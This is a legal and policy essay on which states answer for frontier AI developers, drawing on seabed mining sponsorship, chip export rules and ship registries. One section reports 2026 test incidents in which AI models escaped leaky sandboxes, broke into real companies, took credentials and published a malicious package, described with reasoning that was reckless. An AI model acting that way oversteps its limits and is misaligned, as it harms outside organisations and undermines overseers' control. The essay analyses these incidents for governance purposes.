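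Advisory opinions are not binding, and the court that gave the climate opinion had unusually strong evidence. Governments have endorsed decades of reports on warming, which is one reason the court called the standard "stringent". Scientists disagree much more about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe than about warming. But they have good evidence that models can break into outside systems during tests. A state's duty to require secure test environments would therefore be easier to establish than a duty to stop training.

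### Sponsoring companies on the deep seabed

Seabed mining beyond national waters already combines direct international regulation with a state that answers for each company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a mining company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. It also needs a sponsor, a member state that certifies the company and takes responsibility for ensuring that it follows the rules.

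Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, planned to sponsor a mining company and worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. It prompted the International Seabed Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states owed. The chamber answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

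A sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that make the company's obligations enforceable at home. A private agreement with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders could not check it. The state has to keep its laws up to date, help the Authority supervise the company, take precautions when the science is uncertain, and make sure victims of pollution can seek compensation in its courts. Riskier work requires stricter care. Poor countries owe the same basic diligence as rich ones, because otherwise companies could set up subsidiaries in countries with weak rules and get what the chamber called sponsorship "of convenience".

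The sponsor is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage, and the claimant has to prove the link. Suppose a contractor causes $300 million of damage and can pay only $50 million. Victims could seek the other $250 million from the sponsor only if its negligence contributed to the accident. If the sponsor had good laws and enforced them, or if it was negligent but the accident would have happened anyway, it owes nothing and the $250 million remains unpaid. ITLOS acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund to fill it.

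An AI treaty could copy the sponsorship system used for mining by requiring a developer to find a sponsoring state before a large training run. Sponsors would then have to pass adequate laws, which general international law does not clearly require for AI today. But the gap in liability would probably be wider than in mining, because a small company could release a model that others use to cause billions of dollars of damage, and its home state could show that it had met all its own obligations. Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills address this gap by making the operator or shipowner pay without proof of fault, usually up to a limit. An AI treaty could do the same and also require insurance or a fund that developers pay into.

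### Whether the duty covers AI

Coco and Dias (2024), in *Handle with Care*, argue that international law applies to AI by default, so governments owe duties of care even without a new treaty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead from the human right to life. Courts already require states to protect people from natural disasters and environmental damage, including damage that starts in one country and kills people in another, and the paper contends that dangerous AI is no different in principle. This argument works best for the gravest risks, since lesser harms, such as the theft of a customer database, do not threaten anyone's life.

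Researchers at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, are more cautious. They write in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. They see two weaknesses in the law. The first is that no central body enforces the rules. The second is that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and agents may act unpredictably. But a state may still be answerable if it could foresee that badly isolated models would attack someone, even if it could not predict which company.

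Luo (2026) proposes that a state could meet its duty of due diligence by regulating cloud companies, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. Luo does not claim that the companies themselves owe this duty under international law. The proposal would work better for developers that rent computing power than for those that own their computers.

Other lawyers doubt that a general duty exists. Neil McDonald argued in a 2019 article that due diligence is a standard attached to particular rules, which differ from field to field, and not a free-standing obligation. Governments also disagree. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept a binding duty to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory. The United States told a UN expert group in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence, and Britain and Israel have also expressed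 doubts. Most frontier developers are American, so the government most likely to face a claim already disputes the legal basis for it, though the American position does not settle the law.

### A model in a foreign company's systems

Intrusions by AI models during tests in 2026 show how a claim against a state might go. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machines. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials,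 and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Other developers had similar accidents with the same contractor. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes Meta blaming its Muse Spark model's intrusion on a misconfiguration by Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in a public repository.

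Anthropic has not named the victims or their countries. Suppose that the company Opus 4.7 entered is in Brazil, and that the United States is the state responsible for supervising Anthropic. (If a government body runs the test itself, its acts are the state's own. Britain's AI Security Institute had such an incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions.)

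To prove a breach, Brazil would have to show that American officials knew or should have known of the risk. That would be hard for the first incidents, which happened before anyone had noticed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the company had already published descriptions of milder forms of the same reckless behaviour, but a court might not expect officials to predict a break-in from those descriptions. Since OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, no government could call such an accident unforeseeable, so the same intrusion today would support a much stronger claim.

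The United States has the capacity to act, and the missing precautions were simple. According to Anthropic, they include checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs as it runs. American law also has a gap. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds it unclear how computer-misuse offences apply. Brazil could cite that uncertainty as evidence of inadequate regulation.

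Its weakest point would be the scale of the harm. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to cyber law by independent experts, applies due diligence only to operations that affect another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences". Several hundred rows of a private company's data would probably not meet that threshold, but a hospital network shutdown probably would.

Brazil would also have to show that the damage resulted from something the United States failed to do. The general rules require a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", as the International Court of Justice put it in its climate opinion (quoted in CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change*). A law that only required isolated test environments might have changed nothing, since Anthropic believed its environment was isolated. If the law had required an independent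 check of the network before each test, the check would probably have revealed the open connection. A rule requiring clear limits in the instructions might also have helped, because when Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to prove what happened. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. It then searched some 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Its explanation also changed. In July the company said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an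 operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

A Brazilian court could not compel American officials to search those records. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to records and staff, but it did so voluntarily, under a contract. Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, although Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had promised a full account when it finished investigating. An international court could draw conclusions from indirect evidence, as in the Corfu Channel case, but a government first has to learn that something happened. Britain got its physical evidence in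 that case by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission, which the court ruled violated Albania's sovereignty.

If Brazil won, it could ask for better regulation and compensation, but it would struggle to find a court to hear the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, and China does not accept it either, so each would normally have to agree to be sued over an AI accident. Brazil could retaliate with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the United States, but few governments would start such a dispute over one database. The victim could instead sue the developer in an American court. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action.

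### Liability as a substitute for supervision

State responsibility has the advantages that it needs no new organization, can adapt as the technology changes, and leaves each government free to choose its own methods. The threat of a claim can also change a state's behaviour. In 1870, the British Parliament tightened the law on building warships for foreign wars while Britain and the United States were still arguing about the *Alabama*.

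For frontier AI, though, state responsibility is a poor substitute for supervision. It would be weakest the first time a new kind of accident happened, because the government could say it had no warning. With a powerful technology, that first accident may matter most. Compensation also comes slowly. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and the two governments did not settle until 1992. No payment would be adequate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the responsible state might be unable to pay.

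An agency would make the duty more effective. If it collected incident reports and warned every government about a fault in one contractor's test environments, no government could later claim it didn't know. Its safety standards would help courts decide which measures were reasonable, and its inspection records could provide the evidence that an injured country cannot collect for itself.

If an agency certified a country's AI laws, that country could use the certificate to argue that it had been diligent, much as a state that sponsors a seabed mining company escapes liability by having suitable laws. The treaty should therefore state that a certificate is only evidence of good regulation, and that a government remains responsible if it fails to enforce its laws.

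## Which state is responsible for a multinational developer and its foreign data centres

Brazil's imagined claim over the Anthropic break-in would at least have an obvious defendant, the United States, because Anthropic is American by almost any measure. Other companies are harder to assign to one state, because a developer can register in one country, hire in another and train its models in a third. A treaty that makes states answer for developers must therefore also settle which state answers for which developer.

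A hypothetical company is incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco. Its researchers work in London, it trains its models in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and most of its customers are in India. American investors own 45% of its shares, an Abu Dhabi fund 30% and a Japanese group 25%. Such a company is plausible, since OpenAI has a London research office, Emirati and Japanese investors, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi and very many users in India.

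### Six tests for one company

| Test | Responsible state | What its officials could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | Company filings | The company's legal existence |
| Headquarters | United States | Plans, accounts and safety records | Any decision the executives control, in any country |
| Ultimate ownership | Unclear | Who holds the shares and votes | A sale or an investment |
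| Location of researchers | Britain | Staff, and the work they can open from London | Work in the London office |
| Location of compute | UAE | Number of chips, power use, the customer's name | The training run |
| Market | India | The finished product and its effects on users | Sales in India |

Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, but it reveals the least about where a developer operates. A lawyer can register a Delaware company in a day, and the company needs no office or employees there. If the founders had registered it in Seychelles instead and changed nothing else, a country of some 120,000 people would be responsible under this test for a developer it had no means of supervising.

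The headquarters test is better because the state where a company is based can fine its executives, question them and order them to act. American courts can also make an American company produce records it controls abroad, a power Congress confirmed for cloud and communications providers in 2018. American officials could therefore obtain the training logs in Abu Dhabi without going there.

An ownership test gives different answers depending on how ownership is defined. No country's investors hold a majority, so a majority test would leave the company with no responsible state. A largest-holder test would make the United States responsible. If the Japanese group sold its shares to the Abu Dhabi fund, the fund would own 55% and responsibility would move to the UAE, even though the company's engineers and chips had stayed where they were.

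The UAE could physically stop the run by cutting the power, but finding out what the chips are computing is much harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide that problem into two parts: checking that the developer's declared uses are what it says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six possible methods:

- security features inside the chips
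- devices that intercept traffic between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- staff interviews
- national intelligence

The hardware methods still need a lot of research before they can stop a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, but the staff worth interviewing are in London and San Francisco, so the country that hosts the data centres, and can most easily inspect the machines, would have the most difficulty reaching them.

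India could refuse to let the company sell there, which is a serious threat if most of its customers are Indian, but India could not prevent an accident during training, before there was anything to sell. Suppose the model broke out of a badly sealed test environment in Abu Dhabi. Each of the other three states could deny responsibility. The UAE could say that it had only hosted a tenant, Britain could say that its residents had only written code, and the United States could say that the accident happened abroad. After the launch, by contrast, all four governments might demand tests, and India might ask for results that American secrecy rules stopped the company from sharing.

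### Barcelona Traction

The leading case on the nationality of companies is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). The company was spread across borders almost as widely as the invented developer. It was a holding company, incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and headquartered there, that had set up subsidiaries to build an electricity system in Catalonia. Most of its shareholders, according to Belgium, were Belgian. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and a group led by the Spanish financier Juan March later took over the business. Canada protested for several years and then stopped. In 1962 Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders.

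The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. They reasoned that any wrong had been done to the company, which was legally separate from its shareholders, so only the company's own state, Canada, could take up the case. The company was incorporated in Canada and had its registered office there. The judges feared that if every shareholder's government could sue, competing claims would make international business insecure, especially because shares change hands often.

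Because the court relied on the company's formal nationality, Belgium had no right to sue even though its citizens had lost the money. Canada had that right but did not use it. The court did note, however, that the company had kept its office, accounts and share register in Toronto for decades, so its link to Canada was more than a postal address.

The case concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, a right that a government is free not to use. Supervision is different, because foreigners may suffer if a government neglects it. An AI treaty can therefore choose another test without contradicting the judgment. The International Law Commission offered one in its 2006 draft articles on this kind of claim. A company normally belongs to the state where it is incorporated, but it counts as belonging to another state if foreigners control it, it does no substantial business where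 it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. Under this exception, the Seychelles version of the developer would again count as American.

### American chip rules: headquarters and parents

The United States already uses a headquarters test to decide who may have advanced AI chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that a licence is required to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The test therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company as Chinese. Shipments to China also need a licence, whoever the buyer is. Since January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*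 (2026), the bureau has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

An ownership test has been harder to keep in force. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. It suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, the restrictions do not automatically cover a blacklisted company's subsidiaries.

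Neither test covered renting, so a Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia over the internet without owning or importing them. The bureau closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or the other listed places. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. A data centre that already served such customers has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

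Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is well below what frontier training requires. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange data, and the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, so a developer would find it hard to stay under the threshold by spreading 20,000 chips over 27 sites.

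The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use years after buying the chips, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. The United States has no general authority over a Malaysian data centre, but it can threaten to cut off its supply of the next generation of chips. It has also warned governments that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export law.

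The November rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that the chips will be diverted, but it exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter reports the shipments. If the San Francisco company moved its training from Abu Dhabi to Malaysia, it could probably get its chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor could not. The exemption makes sense as a precaution against China, but it would make sense as a safety policy only if American officials were supervising the company's training runs at home, and no federal law yet requires a licence for those runs.

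### Chinese developers' rented chips

Before the November rule, many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and ran the finished models at home, which takes less computing power than training. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the growing risks of this practice, reported that it was mostly legal under American rules at the time. It was illegal if the customer was blacklisted, hid its real owner behind a shell company, or smuggled the chips into China. Morrison Foerster says the bureau now makes "contestable" assertions about whether some of the earlier arrangements were lawful.

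The best-known case is Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused it of training on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. If the accusation is right, Moonshot's home state was China and the chips were in Thailand, but the United States was the government trying to stop the training. Thailand could have stopped it but had little reason to, since the data centre had a paying customer and was apparently breaking no Thai law.

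Chinese companies anticipated the change. A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some companies had contacted foreign data centres to reserve capacity, and that a large cloud provider was considering doing the same. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Data centres must now investigate who ultimately owns their customers, although they have a financial incentive not to find out.

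Knowing which chips a developer used does not always help identify the responsible state. Researchers have found signs in Chinese models that their developers used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The developers could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in another country, and a compute test would make a different state responsible in each case.

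### The terms for Gulf data centres

The UAE has much better terms than Malaysia. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE inside a five-gigawatt campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. A training run on 20,000 H100 chips would need about 28 megawatts including cooling, so the first phase alone could power several runs at once.

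In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, among the beneficiaries. Other American subsidiaries can apply for approval, which the recipient and every end user must have (Skadden, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). So the invented developer's Abu Dhabi subsidiary would probably need one approval, after which American officials would no longer review each purchase.

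Approval for the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that G42 must become American within nine months, which fits that date. If this means moving its headquarters or parent company, the United States will have used its control over chips to change which state G42 belongs to.

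The bureau justified the change partly by citing the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive technology from diversion (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find it unclear what the United States received in return (*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). Critics worried that G42 would rent its capacity to Chinese customers, which the November rule should now restrict. All these terms concern who can use the chips, not whether models trained on them are safe, so a safety treaty could not assume that either government was checking the models' safety.

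### One lead state, joint responsibility or separate duties

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed banking supervisors the danger of leaving it unclear which state is responsible for a multinational company. Its holding company was registered in Luxembourg, its managers worked in London, and by 1990 Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family owned most of its shares. No supervisor had a full view of the bank, which hid enormous losses until regulators closed it in July 1991. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, responded in 1992 with a standard that one home authority should oversee each international bank's worldwide business, and that other countries could restrict a bank without such an authority. The EU later required banks to keep their head office in the country where they are registered. An AI treaty could require the same of developers, so that the incorporation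 and headquarters tests always identified the same state.

A lead state can see the whole company, and the developer has to share its secrets with only one government. The risk is that the lead state will be too lenient. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead, so Ireland's authority leads on Meta. Other authorities can object, and a joint board can overrule the lead. In 2023 the Irish authority proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The board ordered one, and the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion. An AI agency would need a similar power to overrule a lead state.

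Joint responsibility has precedents in space law and seabed mining. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state is a launching state if it launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If an object has several launching states, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and they divide the amount among themselves. In seabed mining, if a company has the nationality of one state but another effectively controls it, both states must sponsor it.

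Suppose the developer's model escapes during the Abu Dhabi run and does $90 million of damage to hospitals in Kenya. Under a lead-state rule, Kenya can claim only from the United States, and gets nothing if American officials were diligent. Under joint responsibility on the space model, Kenya can claim the whole $90 million from the UAE, which must then try to recover a share from the United States. Kenya would much prefer joint responsibility. The UAE would object to paying for a company whose plans it never saw, and might refuse to join the treaty or demand so much access that the developer would train elsewhere.

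Separate duties would give each state the tasks it is able to carry out. The home state would license the developer and review its safety plans. The compute state would count chips, identify customers, and refuse or stop any large unlicensed run. The market state would require tests before sale and report harm to users. Britain, in the example, would protect whistleblowers. Kenya would then have to work out which state had failed, and an accident could still be covered by neither state's duty if, say, the UAE had checked the licence but the United States had never checked the test environment.

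The most workable arrangement is probably to give each state separate duties and make the state where the developer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters the lead. Before a large training run, the developer would register with the agency which state was the lead and where the chips were. If the lead state did not confirm this, the state hosting the chips would have to refuse the run. This would give a second government a reason to check the run, and it would have given Thailand a clear duty in the Moonshot case. Like any AI treaty, the arrangement would still need China and the United States to take part.

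### After the weights have been downloaded

All these tests depend on someone still controlling the model. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone can copy, run and alter the model. The incorporation and headquarters tests still identify the publisher's state, but that state can no longer make the publisher withdraw the copies. The work by the London researchers and at the Abu Dhabi data centre is already finished, and a change in the publisher's ownership doesn't affect copies on other people's computers.

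The compute test now applies wherever each copy runs, which could be almost anywhere. Caijing reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's largest Blackwell chips. A data centre rule with a threshold of hundreds of chips would not cover that server. India could still regulate a hospital or bank that used the model, but there might be no seller to ban, and a private user could download the model from a site in another country.

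When someone modifies a copy of a model, it can be unclear who counts as the developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. But changes that use far less computing power can remove a model's safeguards, so a person could make a model more dangerous without becoming its provider under this test.

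American export law is little help. The November rule removed a control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created but the government had never enforced, and the category excluded published weights anyway. The home state can act for everyone only before publication, when it can still require tests and forbid the release. After that, every state where someone runs a copy shares responsibility, and most of those states will not know that a copy is there.

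## Jurisdiction shopping: what shipping registries and port inspections show

If states are responsible for the developers based in them, a developer has a reason to choose its home state carefully. Shipowners have had this choice for a century. A ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it, and that country, the flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety wherever it sails. An owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another, often within days, without moving an office or changing a route. Governments never managed to stop this, but they partly remedied it by inspecting foreign ships that entered their ports.

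### How a shipowner picks a flag

Traditionally, a country's registry accepted only ships owned by its citizens, and often required owners to hire local crews. An open registry accepts foreign owners and lets them hire sailors from anywhere. It usually charges a fee based on the ship's size and does not tax the profits. The owner submits proof of ownership, proof that the ship has left its old registry, and safety certificates. The certificates typically come from a classification society, a private body that the owner pays to survey the ship.

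American owners began moving ships to Panama in the 1920s, in some cases so that passengers could drink during Prohibition. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped found Liberia's registry in 1948, and an American company still runs it from Virginia. Competition from such registries also led stricter countries to loosen their rules. In 1987 Norway, which was losing ships quickly, opened a second register that let owners pay foreign crews foreign wages.

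On 1 January 2026 the world fleet could carry 2.5 billion tonnes. *Maritime and other transport*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that ships registered in Liberia accounted for 447 million tonnes of that capacity (18%), those in Panama for 350 million (14%) and those in the Marshall Islands for 318 million (13%). The largest owners are companies in Greece, China and Japan.

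Low costs explain much of this growth, but the biggest open registries also have good safety records. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes their success partly to round-the-clock service, predictable prices and good port inspection results. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flags on 19 criteria, and Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in praising the registries they use, but port inspection results mostly support that praise.

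### The genuine link

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state decide which ships to register, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, which it does not define. A flag state must exercise effective control over its ships, have qualified surveyors check them regularly, and investigate serious accidents. If another country has clear grounds to think a flag state is neglecting these duties, it can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate its own conduct.

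Guinea tested the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state after arresting a tanker, the *Saiga*, in 1997. It argued that the ship had no such link with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which therefore could not bring a claim. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other countries cannot use a weak link to treat a registration as invalid. A 1986 UN convention would have required flag states to have a share in owning or crewing their ships, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect.

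There are still no binding international rules on ship registration, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved the guidelines in April 2026, but they are voluntary. An AI treaty that required a "genuine link" between a developer and its home state would have the same weakness unless it also specified how to determine a company's nationality.

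### Port inspections, step by step

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not change Liberia's rules, but they had full authority over their own ports. In 1982 fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an administrative agreement to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. It now has 27 active members, including Canada, and has suspended Russia. Inspectors apply the main shipping conventions even to ships from countries that never ratified them, so registering a ship in one of those countries does not exempt it from the conventions in members' ports.

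Britain's notice to shipowners, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. **Risk profile.** A shared database rates every ship as high, standard or low risk and recalculates the rating daily. The rating depends on the ship's type and age, its flag, its classification society, the company that runs it, and its inspection record over the past 36 months.
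2. **Inspection.** High-risk ships are due for inspection 6 months after the last one, standard-risk ships after 12 and low-risk ships after 36. The inspector checks certificates and the general condition of the ship, and looks further if something seems wrong. High-risk ships, and older tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships, get an expanded inspection and may not leave until it is over.
3. **Detention.** If a fault is clearly dangerous, the inspector holds the ship until the owner repairs it, or lets it sail to a repair yard under conditions. The inspector also informs the flag state. The owner pays for the inspection and can appeal.
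4. **Ban.** Repeated detentions can close every port in the region to the ship for at least 3 months. A second ban lasts at least 12 months and a third at least 24, and another detention after that excludes the ship permanently.

A ban still applies if the owner sells the ship or changes its flag. Authorities can enforce this because each ship keeps the same IMO number for life.

### How Paris ranks flags

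The authorities also publish a ranking of flags, which feeds into each ship's risk profile. The calculation uses the number of inspections over three years (N), an allowed detention rate (p) of 7%, and a factor (z) of 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty that a result is not just chance. The two limits are:

Blacklist limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1−p))

Whitelist limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1−p))

With 1,000 inspections, Np is 70 and the square root is about 8.07, so the limits are about 84 and 56 detentions. A flag with more than 84 goes on the black list, a flag with fewer than 56 goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. For Liberia's 6,319 inspections the formula gives 476 and 408, the same limits that appear in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also reproduces the published limits for the other flags below. (The report gives no whitelist limit for Cameroon, so that figure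 comes from the formula alone.)

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | Whitelist limit | Blacklist limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

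Sierra Leone has a slightly lower detention rate than Panama but a worse ranking, because its 172 inspections are too few to rule out luck. The white list is also generous. Panama is on it despite a detention rate well above the average, which was about 4% of all inspections in these three years. Paris MoU will change its methods in July 2027. Under its new categories for classification societies, published in *Information on new RO performance calculation*, the top group must be better than the overall average, and the bottom group has at least twice the average detention rate. If Paris MoU treats flags the same way, Liberia and Panama would both drop to the middle group.

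A registry with a poor ranking loses business because its ships face more inspections and delays, and some registries respond. Lloyd's List reported that Panama, then on the grey list, set age limits after finding that ships over 15 years old accounted for most of its detentions. Panama later returned to the white list because a worse year, 2022, dropped out of the three-year count, not because of the age limits. Its detention rate rose slightly, from 5.2% in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025.

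### Have inspections made ships safer?

Port inspections have probably made shipping safer, but it is hard to say by how much. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships had markedly fewer faults at their next inspection. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Better navigation, stronger hulls and stricter construction rules also contributed to that fall, and nobody can observe what would have happened without port inspections.

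Recent trends are less encouraging. Paris authorities detained ships in 2.99% of inspections in 2019 and 4.18% in 2025, and they found no single type of fault behind the increase. The detention rate is an imperfect measure of safety because it also rises when inspectors get better at choosing unsafe ships to inspect. In the Black Sea, where a separate group of authorities inspects ships, the rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

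Certificates can also be misleading. In late 2025 Paris inspectors focused on the systems that keep ships from carrying live organisms between seas in their ballast water. Maritime Professional reports that the documents were generally in order, but equipment often did not work properly or crews did not know how to use it. AI inspectors should expect the same difference between a developer's written safety procedures and what its staff do.

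### False flags and the shadow fleet

Port inspectors can't check a ship that never enters their port. Since Western governments imposed sanctions on Russian oil, a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners has carried it past European coasts to buyers elsewhere. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* reports that the analytics firm Windward put the number of ships in sanctioned trades, including trades other than Russia's, at more than 2,100 in early 2026.

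The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) traces how these ships moved from flag to flag. They first used open registries. When Western governments put pressure on the registries, many ships turned to false flags, claiming a nationality that no government had given them. Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned shadow ships, and sanctions on a company that ran registries had a similar effect on other registries. European navies and coastguards then began to seize falsely flagged ships, which are legally stateless. The number of falsely flagged ships in the Russian shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026.

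Many of the ships then moved to Russia's own registry, which 107 vessels joined between January 2025 and June 2026. Their legal status is now much better, but nobody has shown that they are safer. After the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in March 2026, it drifted in the Mediterranean for over a month. Russia organized no salvage, so Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with it.

False flags are still increasing in shipping as a whole. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO listed 587 such ships in November, up from 529 in April. Fraudsters set up convincing websites for fake registries, sometimes in the name of countries that have no international registry. On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. Warships may board a ship on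 the high seas if they have good reason to suspect that it is stateless, but they have no such general right over a ship with a valid Russian flag, however old or badly insured it is.

### The Metals Company and American mining licences

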